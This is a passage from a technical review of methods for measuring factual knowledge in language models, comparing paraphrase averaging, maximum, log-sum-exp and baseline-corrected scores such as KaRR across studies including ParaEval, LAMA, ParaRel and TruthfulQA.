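Some of the original gaps were too small to need much explanation. On ARC-Easy, the 8B models were already level, and the 1B gap on ARC-Challenge is no larger than the standard deviation between runs of the English model. MMLU is the most convincing case, because its 1B gap of 2.68 points is many times the variation between runs. That gap shrank mostly because the Spanish model rose from 30.9% to 33.9%, while the English model gained less than a point. One would expect this if the Spanish options were awkwardly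 phrased.

In one run on ARC-Easy, changing the prompts narrowed the gap between the 1B models more than paraphrasing did. The gap was 5.3 points when both models got an English prompt without examples. Giving the Spanish model a Spanish prompt reduced it to 4.0, and adding five solved examples in each model's own language reduced it to 1.8. Paraphrasing with ParaEval then brought it to −0.3.

### Rewording one side, and rewording both

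As on MMLU, accuracy rose when Janeiro and colleagues paraphrased only the correct answers and fell when they paraphrased only the wrong ones. The changes were about +8 and −12 points for the 1B English model on ARC-Easy, and about +14 and −13 for the larger models on ARC-Challenge. The researchers take the gains as evidence that many errors come from mismatched phrasing, not missing knowledge. The losses weaken this interpretation, because wrong answers gained just as much from being scored in several phrasings.

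Rewording both sides changed the 1B model's ARC-Easy accuracy much less, from 72.3% to 70.5%, but many individual answers changed. In one comparison, 102 English answers went from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. On one question, the correct option, "They slow down", scored −9.9 and the wrong option, "They speed up", scored −12.5. Their best paraphrases, "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", scored −8.2 and −8.1. These free paraphrases happened to share a template, and the model scored them almost equally, so its original right answer probably came from the wording rather than from knowledge.

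Averaging over more paraphrases narrowed the gap further. On ARC-Easy at 1B, the gap fell from 2.3 points with one wording per option to 0.5 points with thirteen wordings, drawn at random from the paraphrases of three different models.

The effect was smaller in models that Janeiro and colleagues had not trained. They tested Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Nemotron-3-120B and GPT-OSS-120B in English and Spanish. For the first three, ParaEval reduced the gaps on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by 14% to 32%. Llama's gap on ARC-Challenge fell only from 7.3 to 6.3 points. Other reductions varied more widely, from about 7% for GPT-OSS on MMLU to about 80% for Nemotron on ARC-Easy, where the gap had been only 1.7 points. These models were trained on different material in the two languages, presumably with much more of it in English, so much of the remaining gap could be a real difference in knowledge.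 Nobody knows how much of the gap a perfect method should remove.

### Mean, maximum and log-sum-exp on the same models

The same experiment directly compares the three aggregation rules, and this comparison is the closest to a controlled test of paraphrase averaging. The table gives the English model's lead in points under each rule.

| Test and size | Standard | Mean | Maximum | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
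| ARC-Easy, 1B | 2.30 | 4.84 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| ARC-Challenge, 3B | 1.88 | 5.97 | 0.51 | 1.37 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 0.80 | 4.10 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| HellaSwag, 1B | 0.82 | 0.22 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| HellaSwag, 3B | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| HellaSwag, 8B | 1.60 | 1.24 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Janeiro and colleagues conclude that averaging consistently fails to close the gap. On the two ARC tests, averaging widened the gap by 2.5 to 4.1 points. On HellaSwag, it narrowed the gap at every model size, though less than the maximum did at 3B and 8B.

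Lower accuracy is a more serious problem for the mean than the gap is. On ARC-Easy, averaging lowered the 1B English model's accuracy from 72.3% to 67.2% and the Spanish model's from 70.0% to 62.4%. Averaging was less accurate than standard scoring for both languages in all six rows of the table, and less accurate than the maximum too. Because it picks the right answer less often, it is a worse way to detect knowledge on these questions, whether or not equal scores are a worthwhile goal.

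Judging from the procedure, the way the paraphrases were written may well have caused much of this, but Janeiro and colleagues did not test that. Their instructions asked for a long version of each option, which the mean has to include, and they compared the rules using raw sums of log-probabilities.

Suppose a question asks how to prevent a disease and the correct answer is "vaccination". Its short, medium and long versions score −5, −9 and −30, because the long one spells out a whole procedure. The wrong answer "eating fruit" has versions that score −9, −11 and −16. The maximum picks vaccination, −5 against −9. The mean picks fruit, −12.0 against −14.7, and the long sentence alone causes the reversal. (These scores are invented.)

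Length could also explain why the mean did so much worse on ARC. ARC-Easy's English options average only about four tokens, so a long paraphrase can be several times the length of a short one. HellaSwag's endings average about 27 tokens, which leaves less room for such differences. The paraphrased Spanish options also contain about 16% more tokens than the English ones on ARC-Easy, but only 4% more on HellaSwag. These totals are consistent with the idea that uneven length disturbed the Spanish results more, but they do not prove it, because extra length does no harm if it affects all four options equally.

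A fairer test of the mean would normalise for length or use matched templates, and the comparison of rules did neither. The success of the maximum also depends partly on raw sums. When Janeiro and colleagues divided scores by length, ParaEval reduced the ARC-Easy gap at 1B only from 4.3 to 2.5 points. It lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 67.9% in English and from 68.2% to 65.4% in Spanish. (Elsewhere the paper gives the changes under length normalisation as −1.3 and +0.9 points, which do not match these figures.)

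The choice of rule also depends on the target. The experiment ranks the rules by how close they bring two models to a tie, but a rule that made both models guess at random would produce a perfect tie. On ARC-Challenge at 8B, the maximum left a smaller gap than log-sum-exp (0.50 points against 1.11), but log-sum-exp was more accurate in English (57.3% against 56.7%) and within 0.03 points of the maximum in Spanish. On ARC-Easy, log-sum-exp was slightly more accurate in both languages. A researcher who wanted to detect facts could reasonably choose log-sum-exp from the same data.

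The comparison shows that averaging the raw scores of free paraphrases with very different lengths is a bad way to choose among short answers, but not that averaging is bad in general. Matched templates would mostly avoid this problem. They would not avoid the one that Jang and colleagues found, because a model can be unable to use some forms even when every frame is matched.

### Whether the models know the same things

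The ParaEval experiment depends on the premise that the English and Spanish models have identical knowledge. When the 1B models wrote answers to ARC-Easy questions instead of choosing from a list, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%, which supports the premise. But on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the English models led by 4.4 points at 1B, 6.6 at 3B and 2.2 at 8B, even after the researchers added more acceptable answers. The researchers attribute these gaps to acceptable answers still missing from the list. The gaps fell below 2 points when language models judged the answers, but this does not show that the models' knowledge is identical.

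Translation can lose information. Janeiro and colleagues had three language models rate 500 of the translated documents from 1 to 5. The translations averaged 4.51 for preserving meaning and 4.44 for completeness. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, translated English texts into another language and back 100 times. For French, German and Dutch, the share of facts that survived fell by about half a percentage point per round trip with Llama-3.1-8B, and by 0.7 to 1.8 points with Mistral-7B. They did not test Spanish, and a larger translator such as GPT-OSS may do better. One translation probably loses little information, but the gaps in dispute are also small.

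The wording of the training text may also affect how well a model learns. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding paraphrases to the training text raised memorisation of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%, but notes that studies disagree about the benefit. Machine translation tends to make text less varied. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, compared native English with English translated from 24 languages and found fewer distinct words in every translated collection. If a translated corpus repeats each fact in more uniform language, two models could be trained on the same facts and still learn them unequally well.

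The small models Kunz trained on these translations were all worse at predicting native English text than a model trained on native text. The models were trained on different documents, so content may explain part of the difference. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025), models first trained on machine-translated text came within a point or two of native-text models on two tasks, but trailed by 3 to 11 points on a third, in Indonesian. The back-translated model in ParaEval may therefore have been a slightly weaker model of English in general, as well as one that favored different phrasing.

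If the Spanish model has in fact learned a little less, the correct gap is not zero, so the difference between 0.28 and 0.58 points on ARC-Easy doesn't show whether the maximum or log-sum-exp is better. The mean's gaps of 4 to 6 points on the ARC tests are harder to explain this way, because the same models were within about 2 points of each other with standard scoring.

A stricter design controls the facts themselves. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles, and wrote many paraphrased documents about each. They inserted each fact into the training data 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages. They tested the models on new multiple-choice questions and normalised the scores for length. Models trained without the facts scored at about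 chance, and accuracy rose with the number of exposures.

Gaber and colleagues' main finding shows that a model's knowledge of a fact can depend closely on the form in which it read the fact. In a model trained on English and Arabic, reading a fact in one language helped the model answer in the other only 0.9% as much as reading it in that other language. The same separation appeared between two copies of English that differed only in that each had its own set of token numbers. Gaber and colleagues did not compare aggregation rules, but their design would allow a direct test of the mean, the maximum and log-sum-exp, because they know which facts each model read and how often. The best rule would be the one that most reliably separates the facts a model has read from those it has not.

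## Factual knowledge measured over many phrasings

Researchers combined phrasings to measure factual knowledge several years before ParaEval, mostly with fill-in-the-blank prompts. These tests usually put every candidate answer into the same template and accept only short answers, so they largely avoid the differences in length that probably hurt the mean in ParaEval.

### One prompt per relation

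Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, introduced LAMA, the test that most later ones build on. It stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, "born in" and Florence. They wrote one template per relation, filled in the subject and had the model predict the missing object, as in "Dante was born in ...". They counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates.

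The largest part of LAMA has about 34,000 facts from the public database Wikidata, covering 41 relations. BERT-base got 31.1% of them right and BERT-large 32.3%. Always giving the most common object for each relation would already have scored 22.0%.

Petroni and colleagues found that other templates could do better or worse, and argued that a single template therefore gives a lower bound on what a model knows. They compared this to querying a database for "is-working-for" and getting nothing back because it calls the relation "works-for". The lower bound holds only if right answers come from knowledge. Some will be lucky guesses, and Petroni and colleagues also point out that BERT may just have learned which names tend to occur together. A single prompt can therefore also overestimate what a model knows.

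They also tried several phrasings on a small scale. For up to 100 facts per relation, they took ten Wikipedia sentences that state each fact and hid the object. The rank of the right answer varied least for the two BERT models and one version of ELMo, an older language model. But those three were also trained on the most Wikipedia text, so their training data may have included the test sentences.

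### Choosing prompts and averaging over them

Jiang and colleagues looked for better prompts by translating existing ones into German and back, and by mining new ones from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a fact. They then used a separate set of facts to combine the prompts in one of two ways. The first ranked the prompts by accuracy and averaged the log-probability of each answer over the best few. The second learned a weight for every prompt. The table gives the percentage of LAMA facts that BERT got right.

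| Model and prompts | LAMA's prompt | Best single prompt | Mean of best five | Learned weights | Any prompt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, manual and paraphrased | 31.1 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 37.3 | 47.9 |
| BERT-base, manual and mined | 31.1 | 31.6 | 35.1 | 39.6 | 52.6 |
| BERT-large, manual and paraphrased | 32.3 | 35.9 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 50.0 |
| BERT-large, manual and mined | 32.3 | 39.4 | 38.4 | 43.9 | 56.1 |

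The main reported gain, from 31.1% to 39.6%, required mined prompts and learned weights. The gain from 31.1% to 36.6% is more relevant to paraphrase averaging. Of those 5.5 points, 3.0 came from picking a better prompt and 2.5 from averaging. With BERT-large and mined prompts, averaging five prompts did slightly worse than using the best one alone.

Prompt selection can matter because small wording changes can have large effects. Replacing "in" with "at" in "x plays in y position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 points. The mined prompt "x who converted to y" raised accuracy on religion by 60 points, so a prompt can elicit correct answers without having the right meaning.

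In the last column of the table, a fact counts as known if the model gets it right with any prompt. This can overstate the knowledge a better method could recover, because up to 40 prompts give the model up to 40 chances to guess correctly. Janeiro and colleagues saw the same effect when they reworded only the correct options.

Jiang and colleagues also found that, with mined prompts, averaging log-probabilities worked better than averaging probabilities. ParaEval's results favored averaging probabilities, perhaps because its paraphrases varied in length, whereas every answer here is a single token.

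### Whether the answers agree

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) asked how often a model changes its answer when only the phrasing changes. Their data set, ParaRel, has 328 paraphrases for 38 relations, such as "Homeland originally aired on ..." and "Homeland premiered on ...". They checked the paraphrases by hand, and outside annotators agreed with 95.5% of a sample. Consistency is the share of paraphrase pairs that get the same answer, right or wrong.

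BERT-large was the most consistent model they tested, at 61.1%, even though they let it choose only among the objects that occur with each relation. Consistency ranged from 92% for capitals to 44% for ownership. Its accuracy depended heavily on how strictly they counted:

| Criterion | Facts BERT-large got right |
|---|---|
| Right with every paraphrase | 29.5% |
| Right with LAMA's original template | 48.1% |
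| Right with at least one paraphrase | 65.7% |

The strict criterion misses facts that a model knows but gets wrong on one awkward paraphrase, and the lenient one counts some guesses as knowledge. An average would fall between them, but these data don't show where the true figure lies.

When two paraphrases differed only in syntax, BERT-large gave the same answer 67.5% of the time. When they shared the same syntax and main words and differed only in details such as tense, it gave the same answer 78.7% of the time, so even these small edits changed about a fifth of the answers.

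High consistency does not prove knowledge, since always giving the most common object is perfectly consistent but only 23.1% accurate. Elazar and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained BERT-base to give similar answers to paraphrases. When the training also included some ordinary word prediction, consistency on 25 new relations rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. Without the word prediction, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%.

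### Automatic rewording

In *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) combined answers across rewordings instead of choosing prompts by their accuracy. They took 12,500 facts from Wikidata, wrote one question for each of 25 relations, and used software to reword every question in 29 ways by swapping in synonyms, translating it into another language and back, or deleting common words. Each model then generated ten candidate answers for each version, and the researchers added up the probabilities of identical answers over all 30 versions. This sum ranks the answers that appear for every version in the same order as their mean probability would.

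Combining answers across rewordings raised accuracy for three of seven models and lowered it for the other four. With T5-11B, the largest, it corrected some answers and spoiled others. The model placed Pará, a Brazilian region, in Africa when asked the original question, but several rewordings produced "South America", which had the highest total. Asked where the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer is buried, the model first answered Heidelberg, which is correct, but the combined answer was wrong because seven versions of the question produced "Erlangen, Germany" and only four produced "Heidelberg".

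Kamoda and colleagues mostly blame bad paraphrases. One paraphrase turned a Gadamer question into "Where are the goodly places?" When they had GPT-3 write the paraphrases and dropped a relation that was hard to reword, combining prompts helped all the T5 models except the largest. Because they changed both things, the improvement can't be attributed to GPT-3 alone, but it is consistent with poor rewordings adding errors.

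Averaging had a more favourable effect on calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. All four T5 models were overconfident with single prompts, and combining 30 prompts brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. When a wrong answer depends on one phrasing and other phrasings produce different answers, averaging removes much of the model's confidence in it. Averaging is therefore useful for flagging answers that may be wrong, even where it does not produce more right ones.

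### How KaRR works

Adding up identical strings does not remove surface form competition, since "Erlangen" and "Erlangen, Germany" still count as different answers. In *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023) dealt with both this problem and common answers in a single score, the Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio (KaRR).

They treat the subject $s$, the relation $r$ and the object $o$ as latent variables, meaning things nobody can observe directly. A model gives a probability to the string "Shakespeare" but not to the person, who is also "William Shakespeare" and "the Swan of Avon". KaRR therefore works through three kinds of text: names for the subject ($\alpha$), prompts that express the subject and the relation ($\beta$), and text that also names the object ($\gamma$). Written a little more simply than in the paper, the probability of the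 object is

$$P(o \mid s, r) = \sum_{k} P(\beta_k \mid s, r) \sum_{j} P_M(\gamma_j \mid \beta_k)$$

The inner sum adds the probabilities that the model $M$ gives to the object's different names after one prompt. The outer sum averages over prompts, weighting each by how likely $M$ is to produce it.

A high probability may only mean that the answer is common, so KaRR divides by two baselines. One keeps the subject and averages over other relations, as in "Shakespeare married a ...". The other keeps the relation and averages over other subjects, as in "Thomas Edison worked as a ...":

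$$\text{KaRR}_r = \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid s)} \qquad \text{KaRR}_s = \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid r)}$$

The final score is their geometric mean:

$$\text{KaRR} = \sqrt{\text{KaRR}_r \cdot \text{KaRR}_s}$$

The logarithm of KaRR is $\log P(o \mid s, r)$ minus the average of the logarithms of the two baselines, so KaRR is close to a PMI score with two reference points instead of one. Computing the baselines exactly would take far too long, so Dong and colleagues estimate each from a sample of four alternatives by default.

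Take the fact that Shakespeare was a playwright, which is also their example. The probabilities below are invented.

| Prompt | Weight | "playwright" | "dramatist" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Shakespeare worked as a ... | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Shakespeare's occupation was ... | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The job of the Swan of Avon was ... | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The weighted total is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.20. Suppose the answer has an average probability of 0.004 after Shakespeare's name with other relations, and 0.008 after other people's names with the same relation. Dividing 0.20 by each gives ratios of 50 and 25, so KaRR is √(50 × 25), or about 35. Dong and colleagues count a fact as known if KaRR exceeds 22, so the model is counted as knowing this one.

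The weights in this example are more even than real ones would be. A prompt with a rare nickname could easily be thousands of times less probable than one with the usual name, and would then have almost no influence on the result. KaRR can therefore depend mostly on one or two common phrasings, like log-sum-exp in the Canberra example. KaRR also averages probabilities, not log-likelihoods.

Dong and colleagues used this cut-off to score 20 models by the share of 10,691 facts that counted as known. Scores ranged from 3.2% for T5-large to 23.1% for OPT-175B. LLaMA-13B scored 13.9%, while Alpaca and Vicuna, which other groups had fine-tuned from it, scored 8.2% and 19.5%. Light fine-tuning seems unlikely to have removed or added that many facts. It may instead have changed how readily the models produce them, or how the models spread probability over possible answers.

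### Two checks on GPT2-XL

Dong and colleagues compared KaRR with several simpler methods on GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters. LAMA@1 and LAMA@10 check whether the right answer is among the model's top one or top ten. ParaRel requires a right answer to every paraphrase. K-Prompts, the most relevant comparison here, takes the plain average of the answer's probability over a random sample of prompts. It uses the same templates and names as KaRR but no baseline.

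For the human check, three annotators wrote about ten prompts for each of 410 facts and revised them until the model's answers were at least of the right type. For example, GPT-2 continued "The capital city of China is ..." with phrases like "home to", but it continued "The capital city of China is called ..." with city names. Three other people then judged whether each generated answer was right, and the researchers averaged these judgements to rate each fact. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of facts that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order.

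The other check used false statements. The researchers replaced the true answers with ones that GPT2-XL favours when a template has no subject. They found suitable answers for 14 relations and sampled 100 facts from each. A good method should count none of the resulting statements as known.

The table combines both checks. The paper does not report the share of true facts counted as known, but it can be calculated from the published difference between true and false facts.

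| Method | Tau with human ratings | False facts counted as known | True facts counted as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA@1 | 0.17 | 3.81% | 3.81% |
| LAMA@10 | 0.08 | 64.29% | 16.98% |
| ParaRel | 0.22 | 2.66% | 3.17% |
| K-Prompts | 0.32 | 0.00% | 7.54% |
| KaRR | 0.43 | 1.94% | 16.88% |

Plain averaging (K-Prompts) accepted no false facts but followed the human ratings less closely than KaRR. The last column partly explains this, because K-Prompts also accepted fewer than half as many true facts as KaRR. An answer must have a high probability over a whole set of prompts to reach the K-Prompts cut-off of 0.13. A lower cut-off would have let in more true facts and perhaps some false ones. Dong and colleagues set both cut-offs so that each method would label as many facts known as people did in a sample of 200, but the K-Prompts cut-off was evidently stricter on these 14 relations.

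The LAMA@10 result is partly due to how the false answers were chosen. They came from the model's top five guesses without a subject, so many of them were bound to stay in the top ten once a subject was added. LAMA@1 accepted only 3.81% of false answers, but it accepted true facts at exactly the same rate.

The human check also has weaknesses. Agreement between raters was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.4 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The raters judged what the model wrote, so they would give a low rating to a fact it had encoded but rarely produced. The printed p-values also do not fit a sample of 410 facts. With that many facts, a tau of 0.17 would have a p-value well below 0.001, but the paper gives 0.10. If the correlations use fewer facts, the gap between 0.32 and 0.43 is less certain than it looks.

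Dong and colleagues also measured how much each method's result varied across three paraphrased templates. For K-Prompts, they report a variance of 2.34 and a standard deviation of 5.47. These two numbers appear to be swapped, because variance is the square of the standard deviation and 2.34 squared is about 5.48. The standard deviation would then be 2.34, against 0.82 for KaRR. This is weak evidence about averaging over templates, because the researchers ran each template separately, so K-Prompts had no other templates to average over.

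### Why a baseline helps

A method can reject every false fact and still rank facts badly, as three facts with invented probabilities show. Ole Rømer was a Danish astronomer.

| Fact | $P(o \mid s, r)$ | $P(o \mid s)$ | $P(o \mid r)$ | KaRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare was a playwright (true) | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 35 |
| Rømer was born in Aarhus (true) | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 95 |
| Rømer was born in London (false) | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2.7 |

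A cut-off of 0.13 on the average probability accepts the Shakespeare fact and correctly rejects London as Rømer's birthplace, but it also rejects the true answer, Aarhus. A cut-off this strict can exclude false answers that are common, but it also excludes true facts with rare answers. London still ranks above Aarhus because it is a common answer to any question about birthplaces, and averaging over phrasings doesn't remove this bias. Dividing by the baselines shows that Aarhus is 150 times as likely for Rømer as for other people, while London is only 1.2 times as likely.

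The probability has to be divided by the baseline, $P(o \mid s)$, because subtracting the baseline can change the ranking and not only the cut-off needed, as Dong and colleagues suggest. Subtraction leaves 0.05 for London and about 0.03 for Aarhus, so the false fact still ranks higher.

Ratios can mislead when the baseline probability is tiny. If an answer's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the ratio is 100, but the model would still almost never produce that answer. Whether such an increase counts as knowledge depends on the purpose of the test. The increase might be a trace of a fact the model has read once, or only a vague association.

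KaRR also can't distinguish knowledge from a good guess. Dong and colleagues mention that a model could give French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais because the name sounds French. The name would make "French" much more likely for Marais than for most people, so both ratios could still be high. Their false facts all used common answers and did not test for this. Pairing a true answer with a false one that fits the name equally well would be a harder test.

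The K-Prompts result is weaker evidence against paraphrase averaging than it appears, because K-Prompts compares the probabilities of completely different facts. These may differ because of the relation, the length of the answer or how common the answer is. Paraphrase averaging compares a true and a false statement about the same subject, so the false statement already serves as a baseline. But "London" and "Aarhus" would still differ in frequency, and a baseline like KaRR's would help correct for that.

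### Newer models

Models other than BERT also change their answers when a prompt is reworded. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, expanded LAMA to 4,100 templates, 100 for each relation. They wrote five per relation and had GPT-4 reword each one 19 times. With only an instruction to fill the blank with one word, Llama-3-8B gave matching answers to just 2% of pairs of prompts about the same fact. Adding four solved examples about other facts raised this to 22%, and using the question's own template for those examples raised it to 40%. The examples never included the tested fact, so much of the disagreement must have come from the format of the task. BERT-large scored about 17% on these templates, compared with 61% on ParaRel, which limited the possible answers and had less varied wording. A consistency score therefore depends on the paraphrases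 and the answer format as well as the model.

In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested 21 causal and 8 masked language models with a design much closer to paraphrase averaging. For each of 7,731 facts, they wrote a full sentence for every candidate answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They scored the sentences by log-likelihood and converted the scores into probabilities that sum to one across the candidates. They repeated this with five templates per relation.

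With one template, the confidence of Qwen3.5-9B differed from its accuracy by 11.4 percentage points on average. Averaging over five templates reduced the gap to 3.4 points. The averaged confidence was the best calibrated for 15 of the 17 causal models in the main results, which extends Kamoda and colleagues' finding to much newer models. Counting how many templates agreed, without using the probabilities, gave much less useful scores.

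The average is unusual, however, because a template that chooses a different answer contributes zero, even if it gave the answer in question a probability of 40%. The score therefore mixes confidence with agreement. When the templates disagree, Kissling and colleagues also take the answer given with the lowest confidence as final. That answer is probably often wrong, but its averaged confidence is low too, which helps calibration. Their results are good evidence that disagreement between phrasings is a warning sign, but they are not evidence that averaging picks the right answer more often.

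They also found that summing log-probabilities over the whole sentence gave clearly higher accuracy than dividing that sum by the number of tokens. Length matters less here than in ParaEval because all candidates share a frame.

The advantage of a baseline over plain averaging also seems to hold for newer models. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, scored the same claim $y$ twice, once after text describing a factual statement ($z_1$) and once after text describing a non-factual one ($z_0$), and took the difference:

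$$\log P(y \mid z_1) - \log P(y \mid z_0)$$

Rare words lower both scores, which cancels much of their effect. The researchers tested 12 sizes of Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, each with and without instruction tuning, on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. They used the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well each score separates true from false statements.

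| Score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood after the non-factual text | 0.603 |
| Log-likelihood after the factual text | 0.631 |
| Difference, one pair of texts | 0.673 |
| Difference, averaged over five paraphrased pairs | 0.689 |

The contrast added 0.042 to the better of the single scores, and averaging over paraphrases added another 0.016, about one standard error. In English, the averaged difference reached 0.778, compared with 0.725 for the claim's plain log-likelihood. In Hindi, it reached only 0.581, so a baseline does not help much when the model's scores contain little information about truth.

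Srey and colleagues reworded the introductory texts but not the claims, so the small gain from averaging does not show how much rewording the claims would add. Neither they nor Kissling and colleagues repeated the false-fact test. A direct comparison would require running K-Prompts and KaRR on a recent model and reporting false positives for both at the same true-positive rate.

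## Comparisons of likelihood with truth and with internal representations

A true statement can still have a higher average likelihood than a false one after a researcher has matched the templates, varied the paraphrases and corrected for common answers. Wording then no longer explains the difference, but truth may not either, because language models learn to predict what people write, which includes falsehoods and omits many truths.

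### Evidence in favour of likelihood

The best support comes from tests of plausibility, or how well a sentence fits what usually happens. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral, Falcon and MPT models with 7 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions. Some of the sentences came from the 2022 study of event knowledge, in which the implausible version swaps the participants. The table gives the share of pairs in which the plausible sentence scored higher.

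| Plausible sentence | Implausible sentence | Log-likelihood, six models | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor won the award | The actor won the battle | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0.99 |
| The teacher bought the laptop | The laptop bought the teacher | 0.93 to 0.97 | 1.00 |
| The nanny tutored the boy | The boy tutored the nanny | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.95 |

Asking the models gave much less stable results. Falcon and MPT performed at chance with all four prompts. On the nanny pairs, the instruction-tuned Mistral scored 0.73 by log-likelihood and 0.84 with a prompt that showed both sentences and asked which was more plausible. It scored 0.50 with a longer prompt that defined plausibility and asked for a yes or no. Some prompts can therefore do better than likelihood, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

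Hu and Levy found a similar pattern for grammar and word prediction in six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. The less a prompt resembled plain next-word prediction, the less the model's answers agreed with its probabilities. They conclude that a wrong answer to such a prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested.

These results are good evidence that likelihood can reveal knowledge that a prompt misses. They are weaker evidence that a higher likelihood indicates a true statement, because likelihood tracks plausibility more closely than truth. For example, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, but plausible enough that someone who didn't know the answer might well guess it.

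In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues put odd sentences after contexts that did or did not explain them. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" makes sense if the girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween, but not if the text before it only mentions a cute child. The models gave the critical word ("beak") a higher probability after the explanatory context in 90% to 99% of items, but gave the whole sentence a higher probability in only 76% to 84%. Once "beak" has appeared, "yellow tail" seems to be no longer improbable in either context. Words after the critical part of a sentence can therefore dilute its effect on the sentence's score, so a template should end soon after the words that make the statement true or false.

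Learning something about truth itself can also help a model predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studied a very small model trained on artificial text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Over a longer period, it also learned to separate true statements from false ones, because this helped it predict the text that followed. The paper also reports supporting experiments with ordinary pretrained models.

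In this account, the truth of a statement affects the likelihood of what comes next, while paraphrase averaging scores the statement itself. This may partly explain why Srey and colleagues got better results by scoring each claim after factual and non-factual text and taking the difference.

### True statements that are unlikely

Negated statements are the clearest evidence that a language model can assign higher likelihood to false statements than to true ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote simple true and false statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, then added "not" to each. They measured the correlation between the statements' truth and their log-likelihoods under LLaMA-2-70B.

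| Statements | Plain | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| The city of X is in Y | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| The Spanish word X means Y | 0.95 | −0.89 |

The negative correlations come from the last word of the sentences. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country was France, which makes the sentence false. The word "not" usually makes a sentence less likely, but this cannot explain the negative correlations because every sentence in the right-hand column contains it.

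A model that ignored "not" would produce this pattern, but so could one that mostly took it into account, because the sentence has so many true endings. Suppose a model gives France a probability of 5% and divides the other 95% equally among 190 countries, so that each gets 0.5%. The model would complete the sentence truthfully 19 times out of 20, yet "Paris is not in France" would still score ten times as high as "Paris is not in Poland".

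Paraphrasing would not help with either cause. "Paris lies outside France" and "France is not where Paris is" keep the same link between the two names, and Poland is still one of many countries a writer could have chosen. Adding up the probabilities of all the true endings would favour the truth in this example, but they state 190 different facts, so they aren't paraphrases of one another.

A correlation of −0.89 is about as informative as one of 0.89. The model's scores clearly depend on whether the Spanish and English words match, and a researcher who knew that every statement was negated could reverse the ranking and separate true from false quite well. A low score for a true negated statement is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the fact. The scores seem to reflect the association between words such as "Paris" and "France", which favors true statements when they are plain and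 false ones when they are negated.

### Falsehoods that people repeat

Language models can assign high likelihood to false statements because many people believe them. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that people often get wrong, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person who could search the internet.

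The multiple-choice version is more relevant to likelihood scoring. Lin and colleagues computed the probability of every reference answer, true and false, and measured the true answers' share of the total. No model did significantly better than random guessing, and the larger models generally did worse. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 12% lower than a related model with 125 million. This would be expected if models that predict human text better also assign more probability to the mistakes people make.

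To test whether something other than the questions' content, such as unusual phrasing, had confused the models, the researchers paraphrased the questions. The models' scores hardly changed overall. The researchers also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on these versions. Both results suggest that the content of the questions caused the errors. Averaging over many wordings of a question could therefore still give a high score to a popular mistake.

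The overall scores are a poor measure of how common the problem is. For the first 437 questions, the researchers dropped ones that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, and they used what they had learned to write the other 380. The models tested also date from 2021 or earlier, and developers have since added much more training aimed at accurate answers. But the tests show that a false answer can be likely for reasons unrelated to its wording.

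These results do not show that the models lacked the true answers. A model could have learned that broken mirrors are harmless and that people say they bring bad luck, and still give the superstition a higher probability. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to decide whether a model "knows" an answer it could give under other conditions.

### What people choose to write

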